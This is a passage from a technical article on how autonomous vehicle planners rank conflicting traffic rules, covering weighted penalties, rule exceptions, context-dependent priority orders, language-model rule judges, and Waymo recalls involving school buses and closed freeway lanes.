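J = w·x² + (0.8 − x)²

and the cheapest choice is x = 0.8/(w + 1). A weight of 99 gives 8 millimetres. No finite weight gives zero, because the square of a very small violation is almost nothing. The July controller uses squared penalties because its solver handles them more reliably. Its ratio of 1,000 between neighbouring tiers would leave the AV 0.8 millimetres over the line, which makes no practical difference here.

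Linear penalties can fail when the scene changes. Suppose w is 2 and three parked motorcycles are alongside the AV instead of the van, each needing the same extra 80 centimetres. The total penalty becomes 2x + 3(0.8 − x). Each metre over the line now adds 2 to the penalty but removes 3, so the AV crosses the line even though the order of priority hasn't changed.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out these conditions for any number of ranks. Its results hold for convex problems, which exclude choices between separate alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. The paper then calculates which weights would reproduce the strict order in recorded traffic. Engineers often space the weights by large ratios, such as 100:10:1. In two types of scene, this gave the comfort rules a weight of 10, but they needed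 about 89 to take priority over keeping up the desired speed.

Suitable weights also soon stopped working. In a recording of a car behind a slower vehicle, only 9 of 82 sets of weights still reproduced the strict order a tenth of a second later. The researchers suggest using weights most of the time and solving rank by rank when a monitor detects that the weights may no longer be valid. Their monitor caught 55% of the cases where the weights had stopped working.

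Halder and colleagues round the size of each violation so that a single score can keep the rules in strict order. For example, a planner might sort violations of each rule into eight steps, from 0 to 7, and score a trajectory as 8 × (higher rule) + (lower rule). One step on the higher rule adds 8 points, while the lower rule can never add more than 7, so the strict order holds in every scene. The drawback is that the planner ignores differences within a step.

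### How the ranked penalties performed

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the July controller on 150 complex scenes, each about 19 seconds long, which they chose from Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic. They ran the scenes in a simulator in which other vehicles reacted to the car. A separate program checked 25 rules. Twelve of these, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crossings, had no term of their own in the controller.

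The median plan took 28 milliseconds on a workstation, but the slowest took 5.7 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest took 104, and the controller used an unfinished plan about 12% of the time. Some unfinished plans were physically inconsistent. In the worst one, the car's next position was 15.5 metres from where its steering and acceleration would have taken it. The researchers fixed this by recalculating the position from the controls before each move.

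They compared the controller with the recorded human driver and two other planners. One planner followed the route and adjusted its speed to the vehicle ahead. The other generated 15 candidate trajectories, scored them against a few rules, and followed the best one.

| Driver | Compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules | Compliance with 2 rules tied to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.7% | 100% |
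| Ranked penalties | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Route follower | 91.8% | 33.0% |
| Best of 15 candidates | 91.5% | 67.9% |

The two rules in the last column measure how closely the car matched the human driver. One requires the car to stay within 2.4 metres of where the human was at the same moment, and the other requires it to stay within 4 metres and have a similar heading. The human's recorded drive scores 100% on both by definition. A car that leaves a junction one second later than the human, and then drives at the same 10 m/s, is 10 metres behind and breaks both rules without doing anything wrong.

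Including these two rules changes the result. With all 25 rules counted equally, the controller did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. Developers who score planners on their resemblance to a recording may therefore reject a good planner. The controller also had some help, because its route and a weak reference trajectory came from the recording.

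The near-tie on the 16 rules offers limited reassurance because the average doesn't account for rank. Compliance with the rule against driving onto kerbs and similar surfaces fell from almost 100% for the human to 97.1% for the car, and compliance with the speed limit fell from 99.5% to 97.3%. Compliance with the following-distance rule rose from 85.9% to 88.5%. The evaluation program ranks the kerb rule at level 9 out of 10 and following distance at level 3, so under a strict order the gain in following distance could not make up for the kerb loss. The kerb and speed-limit losses came from the half of the scenes in which the car strayed furthest from the human's path.

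The controller's log gives mixed evidence about the ranking. The controller relaxed the route rule in about 17% of steps, the road edge in 4.9%, collision avoidance in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. Relaxing collision avoidance means planning to enter a three-metre buffer, not crashing. Hajieghrary and colleagues see the intended order in these figures, but the route rule is in the same tier as the speed limit, and the controller relaxed both safety rules, road edge and collision avoidance, more often than the speed limit.

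A better test was to make all four weights equal. Average compliance with the 16 rules then fell to 0.9 percentage points below the human's, compared with 0.04 points below with the ranked weights. Setting all four weights to the highest value didn't help, which suggests that the ranking matters and not just the size of the penalties. But the effect is small, and the margin of error on the 0.04-point figure extends to about a full point below the human's compliance, a range that includes the 0.9-point result.

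### When the predictions are wrong

All these planners rank predicted outcomes. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, every trajectory appears to satisfy the rule against hitting people, so the planner chooses between them using a lower-priority rule, such as making progress. The car can then hit the pedestrian even though its order of priority is sensible.

False detections can make the car break lower-ranked rules unnecessarily. If the software mistakes a plastic bag for a child, avoiding the bag outranks lane keeping and comfort, so the car may brake hard or cross a solid line to miss it. A stricter order of priority lets such a mistake override more of the lower-ranked rules.

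Predictions of movement can fail in the same way. The July controller predicts that everyone will keep their current velocity, so in its prediction a person standing at the kerb stays there for the whole three seconds. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop at its braking limit of 5 m/s². It plans ten times a second, so it can respond as soon as the person moves, but it can't stop in time if they step out 8 metres ahead.

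We can learn little from the tests about how often this would happen. In 30 scenes, Hajieghrary and colleagues replaced the assumed velocities with averages from the recordings, and the safety and traffic scores stayed the same. But the simulator gave the controller everyone's exact position, so the tests included no sensing errors.

A planner can allow for uncertainty by ranking the risk of breaking each rule, as Wongpiromsarn proposes. This helps when the software's predictions include uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will cross, but not when the software has failed to detect the pedestrian, because it then calculates the risk of hitting them as zero.

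### Planners that learn their priorities

An engineer can read the weights or ranks in any of the planners above. The July controller also records how far it relaxes each rule in every cycle, so an investigator can look up which rules it compromised. A planner trained end to end on driving data has no explicit list of priorities. Whether it waits behind a van or crosses the line depends on what its training rewarded in similar scenes, and ordinary driving provides few examples of conflicts between important rules.

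A developer can estimate these hidden priorities by experiment, for instance by narrowing the gap beside a simulated van until the car crosses the line. This shows the trade-off in only one scene, and the trade-off may differ in rain or beside a bus.

One response is to check the planner's output against written rules, as Waymo's separate layer does. Xiao and colleagues' method can do this after a drive. It takes a trajectory from any source, searches for one that ranks higher, and fails the original if it finds one. In their first scene, it rejected a hand-drawn trajectory with a minimum-speed score of 0.682 because a better score of 0.539 was possible. They acknowledge that this test would fail many acceptable drives over slight differences, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

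While the car is moving, a learned model could generate several candidate trajectories, and the car could use a written order of priority to choose among them. This makes the order explicit, but limits the choice to the model's candidates. The planner that chose among 15 candidates had this problem in the July tests. All its candidates followed roughly the same route, and it left the road in 26% of the scenes.

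Developers can also build the rules into training through rewards, as in the study that fine-tuned a model on parts of the Highway Code. Rewards are usually added together, so they work like weights, and training maximises their average. Suppose a conflict arises once in 10,000 moments of driving, and handling it wrongly carries a penalty of 1,000 points. A planner that always handles it wrongly loses an average of 0.1 points per moment, the same as one that loses 0.1 points every moment for a slightly jerky ride. Conflicts would have more influence if developers included them in training far more often than they occur in normal traffic.

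Planners built on language models can also write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. If a planner writes "the lane is blocked, so wait for the cyclist and then cross the line", an engineer can see which rule gives way and compare that with the written order of priority. But the model may produce a plausible explanation that had little effect on the trajectory. A developer can test this by removing the cyclist from the simulated scene. If the explanation was accurate, the car should now cross the line without waiting.

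## How should the order change with the situation?

A planner that waits for the cyclist and then crosses the lane line ranks progress above lane keeping. This ranking makes sense when the vehicle is stuck behind a stalled car, but it is dangerous when the road is clear.

If progress always ranks above lane keeping, any time saved justifies leaving the lane. On a right-angle bend with the centre line on the inside, moving a metre over the line shortens the car's path by 1.6 metres and saves a tenth of a second at 15 m/s, so the car would cross the line on every such bend. If lane keeping always ranks higher, the car stays in its lane on the bend, but it also waits behind a stalled car until that car is towed.

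Xiao and colleagues manually relaxed the lane-keeping rule so that their simulated car could pass a parked vehicle. An AV on the road has to make such changes without the researchers. Its developer can write exceptions into the rules, give the car a different priority order for each context, decide during design which values take priority in which conditions, or have the car ask a person or a language model when the situation arises.

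### Exceptions inside a rule

*AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) lists 35 driving rules. Each has a default, such as changing lanes to pass a slow vehicle, and exceptions that cancel it, such as blocked lanes.

In *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) wrote an exception that lets a car stuck behind an unloading lorry cross a continuous line once it has waited long enough, provided the other lane is clear. The program represents the wait as a "driver emotion" that changes from relaxed to nervous. They leave the length of the wait to cognitive psychology.

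Another of their rules lets the car pass along the pavement when there is no second lane. The rule doesn't require the pavement to be clear, so a car that followed it literally could drive into pedestrians. This omission is easy to make because the ban on pavement driving protects people in several ways at once, and whoever writes an exception has to restore each of those protections.

Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, separate exceptions from violations. An exception is a case where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, while a violation is a case where a driver simply breaks it. Their main example is a car at a red light with an ambulance behind it. In simplified form, the rule reads

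G( at a junction and light is red → (stopped before the line) or (priority vehicle behind and car crosses the line) )

The part after "or" lets the car move out of the ambulance's way without violating the formula. A car that stays behind the line also satisfies the formula, so it permits making way but doesn't require it. Manas and Paschke count staying put as a violation in their tests, which would take a separate rule. The formula also doesn't limit how far past the line the car may go, and it has no condition about people crossing in front.

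They tested on recorded and edited traffic scenes and assumed that the software had detected the exception correctly. Checking one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which is too long for a moving car, so they suggest running the check only when something like a priority vehicle is present.

The later survey by Manas and colleagues applies the same method to a solid line, which a car may cross to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The developer has to turn "caution" into numbers. If the AV drives at 5 m/s and needs 30 metres of the oncoming lane to pass, it will be in that lane for six seconds. An oncoming car at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) covers 78 metres in that time. Adding the two distances, the AV needs to see at least 108 metres of empty road before it pulls out. If the vehicle has stalled just before a bend and only 60 metres of road are visible, the exception never applies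 and the AV stays stuck.

Morignot and Nashashibi's logic had a further limit, because it could add conclusions but never withdraw them. Defeasible logic, which a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* applies to traffic rules, can do both. A defeasible rule holds unless contrary evidence defeats it, and a "superiority relation" states which rule wins when two conflict. For the solid line, a developer might write:

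1. If the line is solid, the car must not cross it.
2. If the line is solid, a stalled vehicle blocks the lane and the other lane is clear, the car may cross.
3. Rule 2 defeats rule 1.

This follows the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. The logic also has "defeaters", which block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. Fog, for example, could block the conclusion that the car may cross. Researchers have tried such methods on the traffic rules of Queensland, Australia. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a compliance checker for those rules that handles exceptions, conflicts and wording that is open to interpretation.

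Specificity can't settle every conflict. Suppose another rule forbids crossing the line near the brow of a hill, and a vehicle has stalled there. Each rule has a condition that the other lacks, so neither is more specific, and the developer has to rank them. Twenty exceptions make 190 pairs, although many of those pairs will never apply at the same time. If the developer misses a pair, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, but a car in traffic still has to act.

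### A different order for each context

Instead of amending rules one at a time, a developer can reorder them. Chang and colleagues, who rank rules in groups, give three examples:

| Context | Change to the order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance on duty | Progress moves above the rules on keeping to the road and the correct side | It may have to drive against the traffic |
| Dense traffic, such as a busy junction | Rules that make the car predictable move up | Hesitation confuses other people |
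| Weak brakes | Safety margins and precautions move up | The car needs more room |

The last example may not need a new order. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² and in 50 metres if it can brake at only 4 m/s². If a rule calculates the required distance from the available braking, that distance increases automatically when braking is weaker, wherever the rule ranks. Chang and colleagues have to move their clearance rules up the order partly because those rules use fixed distances.

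Some evidence suggests that people's priorities depend on context. When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate order to each scene, agreement with human judgements rose from 81% to 86%. Allowing swaps only between neighbouring groups still gave 85%. But with the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups have 24 possible orders, and each of the 92 scenes has only about 18 pairs of videos. Picking the best of 24 orders for so few pairs will raise agreement somewhat by luck. An AV also can't have a custom order for every scene. It needs a few contexts that it can recognise beforehand, and these would probably capture only part of the five-point gain.

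A developer can get the same behaviour from a single fixed order by splitting a rule into versions that count only in certain contexts:

lane keeping on a clear road > progress > lane keeping behind a stalled vehicle

On a clear road, the last rule always scores zero, so lane keeping takes priority over progress. Behind a stalled vehicle, the top rule scores zero, so progress comes first. Switching the order and amending the rules therefore often have the same effect. Splitting the rules by context makes the list longer, since 19 rules in four contexts can become 76, but it has an advantage when two contexts hold at once.

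### Settling priorities during design

An AV's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to this domain a statement of which goals the car may sacrifice for which others. Each domain has conditions for entering, staying in and leaving it, and the conditions for leaving also specify who decides next.

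In their example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow as it sees fit, because the three goals have no fixed ranking there. The conditions are quite specific:

- The car enters this domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds.
- It stays in the domain as long as traffic is normal, its destination is unchanged and its exit is more than 30 seconds away.
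- If it is 85% confident that the journey will take over 20% longer than it should, which is the limit the driver has set, it asks the driver what to do.
- If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

Rakow and colleagues would start with cautious guesses about which priorities people want, then use simulations to search for situations where the goals clash. They would show these situations to the people affected and revise the guesses. Cyclists, for instance, may find a car's overtaking intimidating even when it is legal. Showing them simulated passes in different light and on different road surfaces might reveal that spray and noise bother them as well as how close the car comes. The developer can then improve what the car detects, forbid close passes, or give travel time less priority. Any one of these changes may remove the conflict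 so that the car never has to resolve it on the road.

This approach gives people time to think and consult, which a car in traffic doesn't have. But the designers have to foresee the conflict, and Rakow and colleagues present an architecture without results from a working car. A robotaxi also has no driver to hand over to, unlike the car in their example, so its developer has to name another authority or define a safe manoeuvre for the car to fall back on.

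They also leave open how often a car may set a value aside and still uphold it. They suggest, as one possible test, that the car put the environment above efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. A car could pass that test by saving energy on empty motorways and ignoring emissions in towns, where more people breathe them.

### Asking a person or a language model at the time

Designers won't foresee every conflict. Rakow and colleagues would have the car refer unforeseen ones to someone else, such as a remote operator. The car would estimate how long it could usefully wait for an answer, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none came. An AV can wait a minute for an answer when it is behind a stalled car, but it can't wait at all when a child steps out.

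A language model on the car could answer sooner. In their survey, Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and others that retrieves the relevant traffic laws and uses a language model to interpret them for the planner. Manas and colleagues warn that such models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Nvidia tested whether a model can identify when a rule should count. They collected 33,577 two-second stretches of human driving that scored badly on standard rules. Human annotators judged about 85% of them reasonable in the circumstances. The researchers then trained a model to select which of seven rules are relevant to a scene, while ordinary code measures how well the car kept those rules.

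The table shows how often each method would score a randomly chosen reasonable drive above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Reasonable drive scores higher |
|---|---|
| Counting every rule in every scene | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4, without special training | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, without special training | 56.6% |
| DriveJudge, the trained model | 78.9% |

A smaller version of the model reached 78% when it only chose the rules and left the measuring to code, compared with 69% when the researchers trained it to score drives directly. GPT-5.4's result shows why the choice of statistic matters. It classified about 77% of the test drives correctly, but 77% of the drives were reasonable, so a judge that approved every drive would have done equally well.

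DriveJudge grades short stretches of driving after the event, and Sun and colleagues haven't yet used it to control a car. Picking the relevant rules is also easier than settling a conflict between two rules that both apply, which is what Ma and colleagues' conflict questions test. One of the smaller models they tested, with eight billion parameters, scored 35%. Instructions to reason step by step raised that to 37%, access to the official driving manuals and traffic codes raised it to 41%, and training on the benchmark's own questions raised it to 60%. The much larger gain from training suggests that the model lacked the benchmark's order of priority more than knowledge of the rules. Even the larger models' accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when a scene involved four or five rules instead of two.

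Newer models are stronger, but speed and consistency also matter. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested models on driving commands in ordinary language, some of them unsafe. GPT-6 luna blocked all 23 unsafe commands, but it took a median of 1.49 seconds to answer, during which a car at 30 mph travels 20 metres. It also changed its answer on 8.7% of the commands when the researchers repeated them. A model built for the task took 0.14 seconds and never changed its answer, so language models don't have to be slow or inconsistent.

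*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly round a course of cones. The car could keep moving while a model was still computing its response. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway. Whether the models refused to drive depended partly on how the researchers described the task. That would be a serious flaw in a system that decides when to make exceptions to traffic rules, because the wording of a prompt shouldn't determine whether a car may cross a solid line.

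For now, a language model seems more useful for recognising a situation than for ranking the rules. It can detect that the car ahead has its bonnet up and its driver is standing on the verge. The developer's written order of rules can then determine what the car does.

### What a reliable switch needs

Whichever method the developer chooses, the car needs something observable to trigger the change. It can infer that a vehicle has stalled from flashing hazard lights and a minute without movement, and it can detect weak brakes by comparing its actual deceleration with the deceleration it commanded. Other contexts are harder to observe. Rakow et al.'s *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025) suggests that saving fuel could rank below punctuality when the passenger has an important meeting. The car can learn this only from the passenger, who has little reason to say that a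 journey isn't urgent. Relying on the passenger's word matters little when only fuel is at stake, but it would be a poor trigger for breaking a traffic rule.

The observations then have to make the context likely enough. Suppose 5% of stopped vehicles have stalled and the rest are queuing. If hazard lights are flashing on 80% of the stalled vehicles and 2% of the queuing ones, seeing the lights raises the probability of a stall from 5% to 68%. Suppose also that 90% of stalled vehicles, but only 5% of queuing ones, are still there a minute after the traffic in front has cleared. If the two signs are independent, seeing both raises the probability to 97%.

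How much confidence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the vehicle has stalled, G the gain from passing a stalled vehicle, and L the loss from wrongly pulling out around a queue. Switching is worthwhile if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(L + G)

If the loss from acting wrongly is nine times the gain from acting rightly, the AV needs to be 90% sure before it acts, so it should wait out the minute. An AV with an ambulance behind it should accept less certainty, because waiting also delays the ambulance.

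A single threshold could also make a car pull out, return to its lane and pull out again if its planner recalculates ten times a second and the estimate hovers around 90%. Engineers prevent this by using one threshold to switch and a lower one to switch back, such as 90% and 60%. Rakow and colleagues' motorway conditions also have two thresholds, since the car needs 60 seconds before its exit to enter the domain but only 30 to stay in it. An AV that has begun to pass a stalled car should also keep the new order until it is back in its own lane, unless a danger appears.

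The car must still react to danger at once, so a core of safety rules should rank at the top in every context. If every core rule always outranks every other rule, a trajectory that does better than another on one core rule and no worse on the rest of the core will rank above it in every context. A mistaken switch between orders could make the car cross a lane line for no reason, but it couldn't make the car accept a higher risk of a crash to save time. The thresholds in the core must also stay fixed, because raising the accepted risk of hitting someone from 0.1% to 1% would weaken the protection even if the rule kept its rank.

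Finally, when the car switches to a different order, it should record what it detected and with what confidence, which order it adopted, and how far and for how long it then broke the lower-ranked rule. Manas and colleagues give an example log entry stating that a vehicle crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle, which was within the acceptable deviation for an emergency. The planner should write the entry from the values it used at the time, instead of leaving a language model to explain the switch afterwards.

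### When two contexts hold at once

Suppose a developer writes two orders for an autonomous ambulance. In dense traffic, keeping to the correct side (A) ranks above being predictable (B), which ranks above progress (C). On an emergency call, progress (C) ranks above keeping to the correct side (A). Each order makes sense alone, but an ambulance on a call may well meet dense traffic. If the software combines the two orders, it gets

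A > B > C > A

A rulebook can't contain such a loop as written. Its order is a preorder, which means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. In the loop, C also ranks at least as high as A, so A and C must rank equally. By the same reasoning, B ranks equally with both.

The ambulance now has three options, each of which breaks one rule:

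| Option | Correct side (A) | Predictability (B) | Progress (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the queue | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
| Weaves between the queuing cars | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Drives down the oncoming lane | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |

When all three rules rank equally, doing better on one can't make up for doing worse on another, so the rulebook leaves the three options unranked. It can still reject an option that breaks two of the rules if another option breaks only one of those two, but it can't settle any conflict between the rules, which is what it was meant to do.

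If software compares the options in pairs without first merging the equal ranks, the ambulance's behaviour depends on the order in which the program happens to list the options, and may change from one planning cycle to the next. Waiting beats weaving because B outranks C, weaving beats the oncoming lane because A outranks B, and the oncoming lane beats waiting because C outranks A. If the program compares waiting with weaving and then tests the winner against the oncoming lane, it chooses the oncoming lane. If it starts with weaving and the oncoming lane, it chooses to wait.

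A developer can find such loops before the car is driven by having a program combine every set of orders that could apply together and check each combination for loops. With a handful of rule groups, this takes almost no time. Repairing a loop takes judgement. The developer can let one context override the other, so that an emergency call cancels the order for dense traffic, or write a third order for the combination. But writing an order for every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten contexts have 1,024 possible combinations.

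If the developer splits the rules by context and ranks all the versions in a single list, the priorities can't form a loop. To place "progress on an emergency call" in the list, the developer has to decide whether it goes above or below "keeping to the correct side in dense traffic". This makes the conflict hard to overlook, but doesn't guarantee that the developer resolves it well.

### Can a car excuse anything?

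A critic may object that a rule with exceptions is only as strict as the software that decides when they apply. The car's own sensors supply the evidence for an exception, and the developer, who loses money whenever the car waits, decides how much evidence is enough.

The stalled-vehicle example shows how this could happen without obvious cheating. An AV that requires both the hazard lights and the minute's wait will be wrong about 3% of the times it crosses the line. If its developer drops the wait to save time, the error rate will rise to about 32%. Every crossing would still have a plausible entry in the log, because the hazard lights were flashing.

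Sun and colleagues' training method carries a similar risk. When annotators approved a drive that had scored badly on a rule, the researchers labelled the rule irrelevant to that scene. But the annotators may have thought the rule applied and something else outweighed it. Suppose three rules have equal weight and a drive keeps two but completely breaks the third, lane keeping. The drive scores 0.67 if lane keeping counts and 1 if the model drops it, whether the car was 20 centimetres or two metres over the line. All eight planners that Sun and colleagues tested scored higher under DriveJudge than under the standard metric. They conclude that the standard metric scores reasonable driving too low, but a judge that drops rules too often would produce the same pattern.

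The best protection against this is to lower a rule's rank instead of switching it off. Behind a stalled car, lane keeping can rank below progress but above comfort. The AV may then cross the line, but its planner still chooses the trajectory that crosses least. With an exception like the one in Manas and Paschke's formula, every crossing satisfies the rule equally, so the rule no longer favors a short one.

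It also helps if other people can read the exceptions in advance. A car limited to a written list can't add new exceptions on the road, and a regulator can remove an exception or narrow the conditions that trigger it. This reply doesn't work for a language model that decides case by case, because nobody can list beforehand which exceptions it will make. The objection is therefore much stronger against that method than against the other three.

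Separate software can also check each exception. Manas and colleagues cite work by Yu and others on a monitor that continuously compares a vehicle's behaviour with traffic law and keeps records for investigators. But a monitor that relies on the same cameras as the planner will repeat the planner's mistakes. If the perception software reports hazard lights that aren't there, both programs will classify the crossing as justified.

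The law contains exceptions of its own, and a car without them would block ambulances, so forbidding exceptions wouldn't remove the problem. A planner that learns from human driving also picks up unwritten exceptions, which are harder to inspect than written ones. Engineers can also count how often a car uses each written exception. If a fleet reports a stalled vehicle every 100 miles on roads where breakdown services find one every 1,000, its trigger is too loose, even if each log entry looks reasonable.

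## What has gone wrong with priorities in robotaxis on the road?

Companies rarely publish how often their cars make exceptions to rules or what triggers those exceptions. Most of the public evidence about how robotaxis rank their rules comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. In two recent reports, Waymo attributes its cars' behaviour at least partly to the way the cars set priorities.

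A car may break a rule because its software failed to detect something, because the software ranked another priority too high, because the rule is wrong for the situation, or because a person advising the car made a mistake. Each fault needs a different remedy, and the public record doesn't always show which one occurred.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo replied that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children (Los Angeles Times, *Driverless Waymo taxis under investigation after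 failing to stop*).

Waymo explained the general fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus, or of another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The car had detected the bus and had begun to obey the right rule, but its software in effect ranked

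not impeding a priority vehicle > staying stopped for a school bus

Waymo's remedy was to stop putting the first above the second. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to issue a formal recall.

This fault was in the ranking, but a change in prediction exposed it. Waymo's cars already had the features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. The faulty behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus. The two rules had apparently not conflicted in this way before, so their ranking had made no difference. A developer who tests an order of priority with one version of the prediction software therefore can't assume that it will work with the next.

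The ranking probably wasn't the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. But the Austin school district counted 20 violations by 1 December, including one after Waymo had finished the update. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and any before the August release must have had another cause.

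In one of the Austin cases, a student was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and says the company refused. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

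### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then contacted remote assistance, a service in which people answer a car's questions or suggest a path without driving it.

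The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a robotaxi sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi moved. This supports Waymo's point that people break this rule too, but one incident can't show how often they do.

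The agent's advice was wrong, but the car's software also gave that advice enough weight to drive on. Suppose the software was 95% sure that the signals were active, and that agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the others. After a "No", there is still a 28% chance that the signals are active, so the car should stay where it is or ask a second person. If the software had been only 50% sure, the same answer would have cut the chance to 2%. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include how confident the car was or what the agent could see.

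Another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The January case shows that a car can pass a school bus for reasons other than the old ranking. NHTSA hasn't yet established what caused the other cases.

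Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if an officer or camera records it.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating once it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of withdrawing them.

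### Closed freeway lanes

When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the September school-bus incident an "edge case" and said that freeways have different ones. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software director, gave construction and police activity as examples (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), and both caused trouble within a year.

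| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into closed roads or lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October – 6 November | Includes US 101 near Burlingame, California | 8 |
| 9 November | A freeway under construction | 3 |

Waymo describes the first 13 entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, a failure of perception led the cars to drive past signs closing the ramps and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

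The "and/or" leaves open how much of the fault was in the ranking and how much in perception. An outside observer would struggle to separate the two because either can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a planner gives a penalty of 100 for entering a closed lane, multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed, and a penalty of 30 for staying near some other hazard.

| Version of the software | Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty if closed | Expected penalty for entering | What the car does |
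|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 100 | 20 | Enters the lane |
| Better recognition | 90% | 100 | 90 | Stays out |
| Higher priority | 20% | 200 | 40 | Stays out |

Either change would keep this car out of the lane. An investigator would need the probabilities the car calculated at the time to tell whether it failed to detect the closure or detected it and ranked it too low. Waymo may have those records, but its report doesn't include them or identify the "other freeway hazards", which might have been a slow lorry, debris or something else.

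Waymo's remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if the other two changes fail. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Waymo paused freeway driving on 19 May and began to resume it on 25 June.

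The problem came back in the autumn, when three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

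The public accounts don't show whether the car failed to recognise the traffic break or ranked making progress above staying behind the police. The summer update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described that improvement as applying when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped a car that met the police on an open freeway.

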